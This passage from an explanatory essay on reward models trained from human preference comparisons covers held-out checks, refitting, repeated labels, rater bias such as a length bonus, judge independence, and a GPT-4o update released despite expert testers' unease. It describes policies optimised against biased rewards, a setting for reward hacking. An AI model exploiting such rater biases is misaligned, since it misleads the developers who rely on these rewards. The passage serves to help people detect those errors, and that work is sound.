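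These methods need a value for $m$, which developers rarely know. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) calls the corresponding term in its estimation error unavoidable without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and using a selection procedure to choose among them. But their learner observes a numerical reward after each action, so the procedure can compare the rewards obtained with each candidate. They leave preference feedback to future work. If the raters are biased, a selection procedure based on their preferences would choose the biased reward again.

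### What developers can check

Developers can hold back some comparisons from each new batch and test how well the reward model predicts them. The responses should come from the newest policy, since a model that predicts well on older responses may not do so on new ones. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reward model correctly predicts every comparison of the first response with the last. But it gives the first response an 88% chance of being preferred to the second, when the true figure is 27%. A few dozen labels on that pair would expose the error.

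Refitting the reward model on the new comparisons then helps to identify the cause of the error. If the error disappears, there was probably too little data. If it remains after many comparisons, the features may be too poor or the preferences may not follow any reward. Developers also need repeated labels on the same pairs, because a reward model that predicts 50% could be right that two answers are equally good or could be averaging over a cycle of preferences.

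A good fit doesn't rule out a bias shared by the raters, because the reward with the length bonus predicts new labels from the same raters as well as any model can. Detecting the bias requires a judge who doesn't share it, such as an expert with time to check the answers, or a test with known solutions. In the length example, such a judge would choose the long answer 38% of the time, while the raters would choose it 62% of the time. With 100 judgements from each, that difference is about 3.6 standard errors.

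The judge also has to be independent of the training labels. Ye and colleagues report that their online policy beat the IPO policy 78% of the time, but the preference model that judged the two policies had also labelled the training data. Their AlpacaEval result is stronger evidence because GPT-4 was the judge. A different language model may still share the preference model's biases, much as ensemble members trained on the same labels share errors.

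When an independent judge and the reward model disagree, developers must still decide which one is wrong. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, while offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good. OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when such metrics look good.
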